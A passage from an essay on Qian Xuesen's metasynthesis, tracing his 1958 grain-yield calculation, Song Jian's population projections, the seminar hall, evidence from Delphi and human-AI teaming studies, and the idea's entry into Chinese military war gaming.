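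By then the government had been struggling with the cost of subsidies for a decade, so it had reasons to act apart from any model. *To Get the Prices Right for Food* (Du and Deng, 2016) traces grain prices, urban subsidies, state purchasing and controls on the food trade together from 1979 to 2006, and the researchers of the mid-1980s were right to treat these as connected. Their study is evidence that economists and engineers could carry out the procedure on a serious national question. But nobody gave the same question to economists without a model, or to modellers without economists, so the study can't show that the combination did better than either group alone.

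### Qian's grain article of 1958

Qian had already published a calculation about grain on his own, at a terrible time. On 16 June 1958, in the early months of the Great Leap Forward, *China Youth Daily* carried his short article on how much a *mu* of land could produce. A *mu* is a fifteenth of a hectare, and Chinese farmers measured grain in *jin*, or half-kilograms.

Yang Jisheng (2008), in *大躍進中的糧食問題* (roughly, "The grain problem in the Great Leap Forward"), quotes Qian's reasoning. Qian took the solar energy that falls on one *mu* in a year, assumed that plants could use 30 per cent of it, and counted a fifth of the resulting plant matter as edible grain. He concluded that yields could exceed 300 tonnes per hectare, more than twenty times the 2,000 or so *jin* per *mu* then being reported as records.

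The 30 per cent figure is wrong. Plants can't use about half of the energy in sunlight for photosynthesis because of its wavelength, and they lose much of the rest in the chemistry. Plant scientists now put the theoretical ceiling for crops such as rice and wheat at about 5 per cent. With that figure, Qian's formula gives a sixth of his original answer, and it still assumes that leaves cover the ground all year and never lack water or nutrients. His figure of one fifth for the edible share was cautious, since modern cereals do better, but not by enough to offset the error in the 30 per cent.

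Actual yields were far lower. Yang cites one commune in Henan that averaged 172 *jin* per *mu* in 1959, though its officials had reported 626. Inflated figures like this did harm through the state's grain purchases. The government published a harvest of 750 billion *jin* for 1958, but later official estimates were about 400 billion, less than 3 per cent more than the 1957 harvest. In the twelve months after the 1958 harvest, the state took 21 per cent more grain from the countryside than the year before. In the Henan commune, about a third of the people died between September 1959 and June 1960.

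How much of this was Qian's doing is disputed. The evidence against him comes from a memoir by Mao's secretary Li Rui, which Yang cites. According to Li, when he asked Mao in March 1959 why he had believed the reports of enormous yields, Mao replied that he had read Qian's article. The historian of science Xu Liangying held that the article had a terrible influence on Mao and undoubtedly contributed to the famine. *历史研究遭遇政治规矩* (roughly, "Historical research meets political rules"; Hua Xinmin and Wang Zuoyue, 2021) reproduces Xu's judgement in a translation of a chapter from Iris Chang's biography of Qian. The publisher of the 2011 mainland edition had cut that chapter from 30 pages to about one.

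In Qian's defence, he was estimating an upper limit, and he made it conditional on water, fertiliser and other requirements. The official press had been printing invented harvests for more than a week before his article appeared, and Mao had called for examples of bumper crops that March. Even Chang, who is hard on him, thought it might be excessive to hold him responsible for millions of deaths, since nobody knew whether he had written under pressure, to protect himself or out of conviction.

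The first of these defences is the weakest. Qian told his readers that this was no empty talk, and that the conditions missing today would exist tomorrow. He repeated the calculation in September 1959, when people were already starving, and arrived at 78,000 *jin* per *mu*, or 39,000 after allowing for cloudy days and the seasons when nothing grows. A Chinese journalist told Chang in the 1990s that Qian still considered the 1958 article scientifically sound.

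The physicist Fang Lizhi made a different criticism, which bears directly on metasynthesis. He called the calculation completely wrong and regretted that nobody had had the authority and freedom to say so, even on grounds of physics. China had plant scientists who could have quickly corrected the 30 per cent figure.

### Song Jian's population projections

Song Jian's population calculations were much better. Song, the missile-control specialist who had helped to found China's systems engineering society, was a protégé of Qian's, and in the late 1970s he began applying control theory to the size of the population. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) explains that he had almost no competition in the field because Mao's campaigns had nearly destroyed demography and sociology in China, while most defence scientists had been able to keep working.

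In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh writes that a handful of aerospace engineers took over the making of population policy between 1978 and 1980 and produced a strategy that treated people like missiles. Her earlier article, *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), describes how Song took work by the Club of Rome, a Western group known for its computer forecasts of global collapse, and modified it "boldly and arbitrarily". He then persuaded China's leaders that limiting nearly every couple to one child was the only way out.

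To make such a projection, an analyst takes the number of people of each age, moves everyone up by a year, subtracts the expected deaths, adds the expected births and repeats. This works well for people already born, because everyone who would be 30 in 2000 was alive in 1980 and death rates change slowly. It is less reliable for people not yet born, who make up most of a projection for 2080, because their number depends on what their parents and grandparents decide.

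Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan warned that China was on course for 4.26 billion people by 2080, as the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) recounts. China had about 975 million people in 1979, so reaching that figure would take growth of about 1.5 per cent a year for a century. That was close to the actual rate in 1975, but the government was already aiming for 1 per cent in the countryside and 0.6 per cent in the cities by 1980. At 0.6 per cent, the population would be under 1.8 billion in 2080. The difference of almost 2.5 billion people comes entirely from an assumption about how families will behave.

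Families were changing their behaviour very fast. From the early 1970s the state pressed couples to marry later, space births further apart and have at most two children in towns or three in villages. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, find that as much as three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy began. They attribute most of the later fall to economic development.

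Control theory also shaped the remedy. An engineer who treats the birth rate as the input to a system calculates which rate will bring the population to the desired size and asks the government to apply it. But villagers depended on sons to support them in old age, so they had strong reasons to resist a one-child limit. According to a review of *Just One Child* in *Perspectives chinoises*, the missile specialists regarded population as a biological matter more than a social one. Their rivals included Liang Zhongtang, who taught at the Communist Party school in Shanxi and knew rural life well. His political standing and local knowledge could not make up for his lack of good statistics and computers. The state later let Yicheng, a county in Shanxi, try a two-child rule, a kind of local test that had not been part of the national campaign.

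Song's work is easier to defend than Qian's article, because Song had data and his computations were competent. Greenhalgh, his leading critic, grants that the appeal to science helped break a political deadlock over population. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), she traces the policy's core ideas to Western science, so the alarm was not peculiar to Chinese missile builders. Song did not introduce coercion either. Whyte, Wang and Cai show that officials were tracking women's menstrual cycles and pressing them into abortions during the 1970s, and that female sterilisations more than doubled in 1979, before the policy's formal launch.

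The Jamaica Gleaner also reports that Vice Premier Chen Muhua had proposed a one-child policy in 1979 with Deng Xiaoping's support. If so, Song and Tian helped settle a decision that leaders were already considering. Their influence is hard to establish because no minutes of the key meetings are public (Marketplace, 2010). Song's projections probably did more to justify the strictest version of the policy than to bring about birth limits in general.

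Yu Jingyuan wrote a book on population control with Song before he wrote the 1990 article with Qian, and the article's warnings about simplifying human behaviour apply very well to the earlier work. Under the 1990 procedure, people like Liang would have sat with the modellers from the first meeting and could have refused to call the results credible. That would have been a real improvement if they could refuse safely and a missile scientist with the leadership's trust could not overrule them. Qian, Yu and Dai did not say who chooses the experts or what happens to an expert who won't agree.

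This matters most when mistakes take a long time to show. The 1959 harvest showed anyone willing to look, within about a year, that the yield figures were wrong. A forecast for 2080 cannot be tested this way while its makers are alive, and a war plan cannot be tested during a long peace.

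## What is the seminar hall, and has it been shown to work?

The 1990 article described rounds of meetings and modelling, but not where people would hold them or what equipment they would use. Qian filled this gap in 1992 by proposing the seminar hall (综合集成研讨厅), also called the "Hall for Workshop of Metasynthetic Engineering" in English texts. Chinese researchers later built prototypes, the best known for economic questions, but they do not seem to have published a trial comparing a hall with experts alone or models alone. The case for the hall therefore rests on its design and on experiments with similar methods elsewhere.

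### The 1992 proposal

Qian sketched the seminar hall in a letter to Wang Shouyun, his co-author on the 1978 article. It would bring together experts, stores of information, AI programs and computers that could perform billions of operations a second, a speed that ordinary phones now exceed. He compared it to a hall for displaying combat command.

Qian presented the hall as a combination of things that already worked, including academic seminars, metasynthesis, information retrieval, artificial intelligence and virtual reality, which he had named 灵境 in Chinese. He also included war simulation and C3I (command, control, communications and intelligence) systems, which collect reports from the field, display them to a commander and carry orders back. So he drew on military command, but meant the hall for national problems of every kind.

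The seminar and the command post are hard to combine. Qian knew the seminar from Caltech, where von Kármán let students contradict professors. A command post exists so that one person can decide quickly and everyone else can act on the decision. A hall built with the screens and communications of a command post may also adopt its deference to rank, and then few experts will tell the chair that he is wrong.

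The hall consists of experts, machines and a body of knowledge. The experts come from different fields and supply judgement. The machines store data, run models, display results and connect people in different places. The body of knowledge includes statistics, scientific theory, records of past cases and practical experience that nobody has yet turned into science. A session draws on this knowledge and should also add to it, so that the next group doesn't have to start from nothing.

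Qian wanted an overall design department to do this work for the state, as one had done for missiles. The department would study a problem and recommend policies, and the leadership would choose among them. Unlike the missile department, it would only advise, so ministries could ignore it.

### One question in a session

Suppose the government of an island city with a single port asks whether the city has enough rice in reserve in case a typhoon closes the port. The design department has to turn this into a question experts can answer, such as how many days after a severe typhoon the first grain ship could unload. If it asked instead how long the port would take to return to normal, the estimates would be much longer.

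Five experts answer 10, 12, 15, 30 and 33 days. The mean is 20, which none of them believes. The chair asks for reasons and learns that the first three were thinking about damaged cranes, which crews can repair in about two weeks. The other two expect the storm to leave silt and a wreck or two in the shipping channel, which they think would take a month to clear.

The mean hides this disagreement and leads to a poor decision. If the city stores rice for 20 days and the first three experts are right, it has bought 5 to 10 days' supply that it did not need. If the other two are right, it runs out 10 to 13 days before the first ship. Storing the median, 15 days, would leave it short for even longer. Seeing the two camps gives the city a better option: it can keep a dredger on the island, which might turn the long closure into a short one. The city could not have found this option by averaging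 the five numbers in any way.

The computers now retrieve depth surveys of the channel and records of earlier typhoons, and simulate the storm with different amounts of silt. If the surveys show that past storms hardly changed the channel, the two pessimists may revise their estimates. If the records are not enough to settle the matter, the group should report two scenarios. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, similarly advises that when experts differ, it may be best to analyse their judgements separately.

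Software can help keep track of such a disagreement. Tang Xijin, a systems scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, developed a discussion tool that records each person's remarks with their keywords. It then draws a map on which people who raise similar points appear close together. In the port example, three people would appear near "cranes" and two near "channel". The chair can see from the map that there are two camps, but not which is right.

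The chair closes the discussion when the experts find the results credible, as the 1990 procedure specifies. The city government then decides how much rice to buy. In practice the chair has a good deal of power, because he or she has to judge whether a silent expert agrees or has given up arguing.

The result also depends on what is in the database. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) recounts a 1930s experiment in which people estimated the coming year's membership of the American Communist Party. Of 246 people given no information, some guessed below 25,000, and others clustered around 100,000, around 500,000 or in the millions. Another 376 people saw the true figures for the previous five years, and 83 per cent of them answered between 30,000 and 40,000. When the first group saw those figures multiplied by five, 76 per cent answered between 150,000 and 200,000. Shared data produced agreement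 whether or not the data were true. Experts shown China's inflated official harvest figures in 1958 might have agreed just as closely.

### The macroeconomic project

In 1999 the National Natural Science Foundation of China began funding a major project to build a hall that would support macroeconomic decisions. Dai Ruwei, Qian's co-author in 1990, led the project. His group at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation worked on the overall architecture, while Tang and her senior colleague Gu Jifa worked on modelling and ways to support group discussion. Cao Longbing, a computer scientist who trained in Dai's field and later moved to Sydney, worked on software agents, programs that carry out tasks such as finding data or running a model for the user. Cao and Dai later developed these ideas into a general theory of what they called metasynthetic computing.

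The team moved the hall from a room to a network so that experts in different cities could take part and use the same data and models. One test problem was forecasting the growth of China's gross domestic product (GDP). An expert might start from a model's forecast, argue that it left out a planned rise in public investment, and ask for another run.

The project's publications describe the architecture and software in much more detail than the results. They show that a group could build such a system and hold a discussion in it, but they do not seem to include a scored series of forecasts with a comparison group.

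A few good GDP forecasts would have been weak evidence that the hall worked. According to revised official figures, the economy grew by 7.7 per cent in 1999 and by 8.5, 8.3, 9.1 and 10.0 per cent in the next four years. Someone who predicted the previous year's rate each time would have missed by 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 of a percentage point. If the hall was no better than this rule, and each had an even chance of coming closer in any year, the hall would still have had one chance in sixteen of coming closer in all four. The statistics bureau also later raised its figure for 2002 growth from 8.0 to 9.1 per cent, so a forecast that looked perfect in early 2003 turned out to be more than a point too low.

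### What a proper trial would measure

A useful trial would compare experts alone, models alone and a hall that combines them, which the grain-price study did not do. It would need many questions with known answers and a scoring rule chosen in advance. American intelligence agencies paid for a similar trial in 2019. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) report in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* how their system, SAGE, performed over eight months on 398 questions about topics such as elections, oil prices and disease.

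SAGE showed 547 paid volunteers historical data and, in some groups, forecasts from statistical models. A separate control group of 538 people had neither. The organisers scored forecasts by their squared error, so lower scores are better, and always answering "fifty-fifty" on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The best official SAGE method scored 0.3065 against 0.3398 for the best control method, an improvement of about 10 per cent.

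Very little of that gain came from adding machine forecasts to the final total. The best SAGE method also drew on the control group's forecasts, so it had twice as many people. The researchers later calculated that a better formula for combining the control group's answers would have closed 31 per cent of the gap. Applying it to both groups of people closed 97 per cent. Earlier in the process, groups who could see model forecasts scored 6 per cent better than those who could not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among individuals, only the skilled forecasters benefited from seeing them.

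On questions where everyone had a forecast, the best statistical models beat the average person but came slightly behind the best combination of people. The models and the people tended to fail on different questions, which is a good reason to combine them. But Benjamin and his co-authors used fairly simple statistical models, and much stronger systems now exist.

Newer evidence makes the comparison with machines alone more important. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves an average performer from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. But only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested AI alone, and in those the combination scored an average of 0.35 standard deviations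 below whichever of the two was better by itself.

A hall could therefore do better than its experts alone and still do worse than its models alone. The averages can't show that this would happen, because they cover very different tasks, few of which resemble a panel of economists revising a model over several weeks. But since it could happen, a trial would be incomplete unless it also measured how the models perform on their own. The combination also did better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the division of labour may not be the cause.

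Western researchers were testing computers in meetings before Qian wrote his letter. A group decision support system typically lets people type in ideas, see everyone's contributions on a shared screen and vote. By mid-1998, researchers had run about 200 controlled experiments on such systems. *An assessment of group support systems experimental research* (1998) found that comparisons with ordinary face-to-face meetings most often showed no difference. The computer-supported meetings did better on only 16.6 per cent of the hypotheses tested in these comparisons.

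Those systems mostly organised conversation, while Qian's hall also has models of the problem. *Decision Support System Effectiveness* tested computer aids for analysing decisions, which are closer to that part of the hall. Teams of three students ran companies in a business game for eight weeks, and the teams with the aid made significantly better decisions. The aided teams all came from one section of a course and the unaided teams from another, so differences between the classes may explain some of the gap. Unlike an economy, a business game also has rules that its designers know completely.

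### Delphi, or keeping the experts apart

In the early 1950s, researchers at RAND had developed a different way of combining expert opinions, called the Delphi method. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A director sends them a summary of the group's answers, usually the median and the range of the middle half, and they answer again. After a few rounds, the median becomes the group's estimate.

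Qian wanted the hall's experts to argue until they understood one another, whereas RAND's researchers removed argument from Delphi because they thought it gave too much influence to whoever talked most. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested RAND's view on students with questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In one experiment, the questionnaire groups came closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion groups on 7, too small a difference to be conclusive. In another, 23 people answered 20 questions. After anonymous feedback, the group's median answer improved on eight questions and got worse on four. When the participants then discussed the questions in small groups, nine answers improved and eight got worse.

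Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell in which groups forecast 16 economic indicators, a task much like that of the Chinese project. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indicators, and groups free to use any method were more accurate on 2. When the Delphi groups then met to discuss some of their forecasts, most of those forecasts got worse.

A defender of the hall can reply that students discussing African telephones had no new information to exchange. In the port example, a discussion would bring out the problem with the channel, and participants could then use the computers to look up the surveys. In a basic Delphi, the two pessimists would see only that the median was 15 and the middle half of the answers ran from 12 to 30. They might move towards 15 without anyone learning about the silt. Some versions of Delphi avoid this by circulating reasons along with the numbers.

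Sackman, who also worked at RAND, thought that the agreement Delphi produced among experts was specious. He compared it to the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's experiments in a dark room, where a fixed point of light seems to move. People who hear one another's estimates of the movement soon converge on a common figure, although the light has not moved. Sackman also doubted that the experts were thinking hard. He timed himself on one questionnaire of 207 items and spent an average of 19 seconds on each.

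Later results were more favorable to Delphi. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review of the experiments, found that Delphi groups did better than simple statistical pooling of opinions in 12 studies and worse in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. Delphi was not consistently better than other structured procedures, so much of the benefit may come from having a structured procedure at all. The seminar hall has one too and might share that benefit, but nobody seems to have tested it in such a comparison.

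Researchers have since brought AI into Delphi in two different ways. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses one language model for every role, including the mediator and a series of different experts, while people only specify the problem. This is fast and cheap, but the simulated experts probably share the model's mistakes. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) is closer to Qian's idea because AI helps synthesise the material and a small panel of senior experts interprets it.

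### What rank does to agreement

Senior experts bring rank as well as knowledge to a discussion. Tan, Wei and Watson (1993), in *Dampening Status Influence Using a Group Support System*, measured the effect of rank in an experiment at the National University of Singapore. They put 288 students into groups of four. Each group also had a teaching assistant who was secretly following a script. The groups acted as juries and decided how much money to award a plaintiff. In the first round the assistant named double the highest sum proposed by a student, then urged everyone to agree on it. The assistant lowered the figure by 5 per cent after every other round, and the discussion lasted at most eight rounds.

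Twelve of the groups that talked without computers had a case with no guidelines for working out a fair award, and ten of them agreed completely on the assistant's figure. That figure came from a formula unrelated to the merits of the case. When groups typed their views instead of speaking, the assistant had less influence and more disagreement remained. The students' final answers kept 41 per cent of their original spread when the students typed in the same room, 62 per cent when they typed apart, and about 1 per cent when they spoke aloud.

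This is a serious problem for Qian's stopping rule. Ten of those groups would have passed it because everyone had accepted the result, while a group that still disagreed would have failed even if its members had good reasons. The students were strangers doing an artificial task, and economists with reputations to protect might resist for longer. But a teaching assistant has far less power over a student than a minister or a famous scientist has over a Chinese researcher's career.

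Deference of this kind also occurs outside Asia. Tan, Wei and colleagues (1998), in *Reducing Status Effects with Computer-Mediated Communication*, ran matching experiments in Singapore and the United States and found that communicating by computer reduced the influence of status in both. In the Singapore groups, status continued to influence people for longer after the discussion. But Weisband (1993), in *Overcoming social awareness in computer-supported groups*, found that low-status members of three-person groups did not gain influence, as expected, when the discussion moved to computers. Knowing who held which position seemed to matter more on the screen, perhaps because people had little else to judge one another by.

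A hall full of well-known specialists would have the same difficulty. Hiding their names might not help much, since people in a small field recognise one another's arguments. Some military courts use an older precaution and have the most junior member vote first. A hall could do the same by having every expert enter an estimate, with reasons, before the chair or anyone senior speaks.

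## Which work did Qian give to people and which to computers?

Qian gave computers the calculation, the storage of information and any reasoning that programmers could reduce to explicit rules. He left to people whatever depended on experience, imagination or a sudden idea, and he put people in charge of the whole. He called this "human-machine combination, with people in the lead" (人机结合，以人为主). He wanted people and computers to work together this way in the seminar hall, and he based the approach on a theory of thinking that he had begun about a decade earlier.

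### Noetic science

In 1980 Qian proposed a field called 思维科学, which English texts translate as "noetic science", after a Greek word for the intellect. Its purpose was to explain human thinking well enough for computers to do some of it. He wanted it to combine logic, linguistics, brain research and algorithm design. He also distinguished three kinds of thinking.

Logical thinking moves step by step from premises to a conclusion. A staff officer uses it to work out when a depot will run out of ammunition, by dividing the stock by the daily rate of fire. Thinking in images takes in many features at once. Readers recognise a badly written character at a glance and usually can't say which stroke they recognised it by. Inspiration is a solution that arrives suddenly, often after the person has put the problem aside. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, for example, was stepping onto a bus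 when he saw a connection he needed for his work on a new class of functions. Qian thought that creative breakthroughs always required inspiration as well as logic and images.

Only logical thinking had a mature theory, and computers were already good at it. Qian considered thinking in images the most promising subject for research. Dai Ruwei, his co-author on the 1990 article, had useful experience in this area from working on programs that read handwritten Chinese characters. There are thousands of characters and everyone writes them differently, so nobody can write down a complete set of rules for reading them.

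Much of the AI of the 1980s depended on such rules. An expert system stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds of rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect that disease". Japan's government began a ten-year project in 1982 to build computers for logical inference, and China included intelligent computers in its own high-technology programme of 1986. Rule-based systems worked in narrow fields but often failed on cases their designers had not foreseen. By the early 1990s Qian and Dai had concluded that researchers should stop trying to build an intelligent machine that left people out and aim instead for an intelligent system made of people and machines.

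They described humans and computers with two terms from the Chinese philosopher Xiong Shili. One, 量智, roughly means quantitative wisdom and covers analysis and calculation. The other, 性智, is a qualitative grasp of the whole, which they thought computers lacked. Cao (2008), in *Metasynthetic Computing for Solving Open Complex Problems*, keeps this division between human qualitative intelligence and machine quantitative intelligence. In his outline of a session, experts brainstorm, argue, negotiate and rank solutions over more than a dozen steps, and computer simulation appears by name in only one, near the end.

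The theory is hard to reconcile with a permanent division of labour between people and computers. If noetic science described human thinking precisely enough for computers to imitate it, fewer tasks would remain that only people could do. Qian had reason to expect slow progress, because he classed the brain as an open complex giant system. But engineers turned out not to need a theory of the brain. They can train a neural network to read handwriting by adjusting its many numerical settings until its outputs match a large set of examples, even though no one has fully explained how people read it.

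### Three claims in one slogan

Qian's slogan combines a claim about skill, a claim about teamwork and a claim about authority:

- People are better than computers at some of the work.
- People and computers together do better than either would alone.
- People should have the final say.

The Chinese phrase 以人为主 can mean that people do the main part of the work or that they are in charge of it, so the two ideas are easy to confuse. Cao writes in his paper that people control the problem-solving, but also that automated systems play the major role for some problems. He lists how to divide tasks between people and machines during a session as an unsolved question.

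A person and a computer with different skills won't necessarily do better together than the better of them would alone. Suppose an analyst and a program each judge whether 100 reported missile launchers are real or decoys. The program is right 90% of the time and the analyst 80%, and their errors are independent. On average, both will be right about 72 launchers, only the program about 18, only the analyst about 8, and neither about 2. If the team accepts every answer they agree on, whether it does better than the program alone depends on how it settles the 26 cases where they disagree.

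Tossing a coin would settle 13 of the 26 disagreements correctly, for a total of 85, which is better than the analyst but worse than the program. To beat the program, the team has to settle more than 18 of the 26, or 69 per cent, correctly. If the program improves to 98 right answers, there are only about 21 disagreements, but the team has to settle more than 92 per cent of them correctly. The analyst is still sometimes right when the program is wrong, but this is now much harder to use.

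In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that a team's advantage depends on whether each party can identify and correct the other's errors. For the team to have an advantage in the launcher example, the analyst must correct more of the program's mistakes than he or she adds by overruling good answers. Campagner and his co-authors also examined seven clinical cases and found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people may stop correcting a much stronger algorithm even where they could.

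Earlier experiments fit this analysis. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments. When people were better than AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than AI alone.

Even if people are better at some tasks and a team of people and computers beats either alone, it doesn't follow that people should have the final say. The analyst contributes correct judgments of the 8 launchers that only he or she judges correctly. The team might make the best use of those judgments if the analyst gave an opinion with reasons and the program made the final decision. Dawes similarly used a formula to combine what experts had picked out.

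Human authority can also be justified where people have no advantage in skill. A patient decides whether to have an operation, although the surgeon knows far more about it, because the patient has to live with the result. In many countries a legislature decides whether to go to war, although generals know more about fighting. Even if a computer makes better forecasts, people may want a human commander because they can question and punish one, or because the war is supposed to serve human purposes. Political leaders also have their own reasons for wanting one.

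Arguing that people should have authority because of their skill requires an extra premise, such as that whoever settles disagreements most accurately should have the final say. The argument is then valid, but its supporters would have to hand the decision to computers if tests showed that computers settled disagreements better. Anyone who would refuse must already have another reason for keeping people in charge.

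### Licklider and Engelbart

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership of this kind in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), about thirty years before the seminar hall. He had kept a record of his working time and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating or plotting graphs. Once he spent hours making data sets comparable, then needed only seconds to see the answer. He proposed that people set the goals, form hypotheses and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work in between.

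This is close to Qian's division of labour, but Licklider wanted a much faster exchange, with the computer responding as quickly as a colleague in conversation. He imagined a commander trying to run a battle with the computing methods of 1960, which meant explaining the problem to a programmer and waiting days for an answer. The battle would be over before the second step of the plan. Qian's procedure, with its meetings and rebuilt models, suits a price reform better than a battle already under way.

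Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually do better at thinking, and he presented the partnership as an interim stage. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines alone to solve many militarily significant problems before 1980, but said the interim might last 10 years or 500. Qian made human leadership a principle with no end date. Rapid progress in AI therefore fits Licklider's account, but defending Qian's requires a reason for human leadership other than the weakness of machines.

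Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) under an Air Force contract. In it, he imagined an architect working at a screen about three feet wide with help from a computer he called a "clerk". The architect thinks up the layouts and specifies the walls, while the computer draws the hillside site from survey data, redraws it after each change, and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

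Like Qian, Engelbart was interested in whole systems. He treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as parts of one system, and he thought any added intelligence belonged to the whole. He called for a systems-engineering approach to improving it. He wanted hunches and a "feel for a situation" to work alongside formal methods and electronic aids, which is also the aim of metasynthesis. He also described an "executive capability", the ability to select the right operation at the right time, and traced it to habit, strategy, intuition and learned method. People direct the work throughout his examples, but he did not develop this into a principle about who should hold authority.

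Engelbart took the term "intelligence amplification" from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Qian had helped turn cybernetics into an engineering science, so this shared background could explain much of the resemblance even if neither man borrowed from the other.

Qian differed most from Engelbart in where he wanted to start. Engelbart proposed to start with computer programmers, because better programming would help his team build the next version of the system. He thought no existing theory could evaluate such a system, so researchers would have to experiment. In 1968 he showed an audience in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, linked documents and shared screens. Qian started with national policy, where a single problem could occupy a panel for months and nobody could repeat the decision under different conditions. That made his proposal more ambitious and much harder to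 improve by trial and error.

### Is the claim about skill still true?

Wu and Or (2025) updated the claim about skill for modern AI in *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*. They proposed extending metasynthesis to include agents built on language models as active participants. But they wanted people to keep a guiding role, because these agents did not inherently have forward-looking intuition, contrarian causal reasoning or the ability to experiment as they went along. Qian's idea of inspiration includes much of what they listed. Results from the same year count against parts of this view.

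Experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching the score needed for a gold medal. About one in ten human contestants reached that score. The organisers look for problems that standard methods do not solve directly, so a contestant usually has to find an unexpected idea before doing the routine work. Either the computers had something that served the same purpose as inspiration, or Qian was wrong that creative work needs it. In both cases, inspiration is not a reason to reserve such work for people.

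A defender of Qian can fairly point out that people chose the olympiad problems, and that Qian wanted people to choose what to work on. Researchers have to decide what to try next, without an olympiad contestant's assurance that every problem has a solution within reach.

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, automated some of those decisions. Its language models wrote variations on a program, an automatic test scored each one, and the best became starting points for the next round. The system found a new rule for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centres, which is an operations research problem. The company said the rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing capacity. This cycle of proposing, testing and revising resembles metasynthesis with language models in place of the experts.

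Together, AlphaEvolve and the olympiad results refute the claim that only people can come up with useful new ideas or learn from experiments. AlphaEvolve is not evidence that computers choose goals well, because engineers set its goal and wrote its test.

### Does war restore the claim?

AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence about how it would perform in command, because mathematics is a favourable case. A failed attempt at a proof wastes only time and computing, and other mathematicians can check a finished proof line by line. AlphaEvolve likewise had a test that scored every program it produced. A commander has no comparable check before an attack, has little data from similar battles, and faces an enemy who is trying to mislead him.

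The strongest part of this reply is that an enemy would look for situations that a military AI handles badly. This has already been done with a Go program that was normally stronger than any human professional. Researchers trained another program to search for its weaknesses, and the American amateur Kellin Pelrine learned a winning method from their results. In 2023 he beat the Go program in 14 of 15 games. It was excellent on average, but an opponent can keep steering the game towards the positions it handles worst.

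People have such weaknesses too. In 1944 the Allies persuaded German commanders that the main invasion of France would come near Calais, and the Germans kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings in Normandy. Having an enemy is therefore a reason to use judges with different weaknesses. This supports the claim about teamwork more than the claim that people have better judgement.

Even this benefit depends on the judges making different mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes the correlation between human and machine errors in its model of what a team can gain. If the analyst and the program study the same satellite image, a good decoy may fool both. Suppose the analyst misjudges every launcher that the program misjudges, plus 10 others. No way of settling their disagreements can then raise the team above 90, because the analyst is never right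 when the program is wrong. The analyst would help more by drawing on a separate source, such as a prisoner's account.

Scarce data and slow feedback also make human intuition less reliable. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long held opposing views of expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it can be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. Chess players meet these conditions, unlike long-range political forecasters. The PLA has not fought a large war since 1979, so few of its serving commanders can have learned from one.

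Direct tests of AI in war games are useful here mainly as a warning about how to read their results. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), an agent based on a language model played against two demonstration opponents in 16 scenarios. It won about 41 per cent of the time overall, but its average win rate in individual scenarios ranged from 5 to 65 per cent. In one scenario it won every game against one opponent and none against the other. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the win rates are out of date, but the wide spread is still a reason to test a system in many scenarios, and from both sides, before trusting it in a new one.

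Some objections to military AI will also last longer than others. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) refers to the models' poor reasoning, and cites earlier warnings that they escalate conflicts disproportionately and should serve only as aids to human operators. The models' reasoning has since improved, which greatly weakens the first objection. Better reasoning may not remove the worry about escalation, because that worry is partly about how much risk a system will accept and for what purpose.

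The differences between war and mathematics therefore restore only part of Qian's claim about skill. Because of them, we can't conclude from a mathematical proof that an AI would command better than a general. But they don't show that the general would command better, and they don't support the idea that some kinds of thinking belong entirely to people.

People still sometimes know things the computer does not. In Paul Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this evening, but an acquaintance knows that he has just broken his leg. An officer who has spent the night with an exhausted battalion may have similar knowledge. This is a good reason to consult the officer, but the officer can report it whether a person or a computer makes the final decision.

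## How did metasynthesis enter Chinese war gaming and command research?

Metasynthesis reached Chinese war gaming mainly through Hu Xiaofeng, a PLA officer who trained in the systems engineering department that Qian had encouraged in Changsha. Hu later ran the military's computer war-gaming programme at the National Defense University. His team built games that commanders trained on. It also proposed a seminar hall for military strategy, but this seems to have remained a proposal.

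### Hu Xiaofeng's games

The Gulf War of 1991 convinced the PLA that it was not ready for a modern, high-technology war, and its academies and headquarters began writing software to simulate one. The early results were poor, according to War on the Rocks. Programmers and officers worked badly together, and separate centres duplicated each other's work. Leaders did not trust early programs such as "Joint 99" and the "Red Star System", staff offices did not know them, and units did not want to use them.

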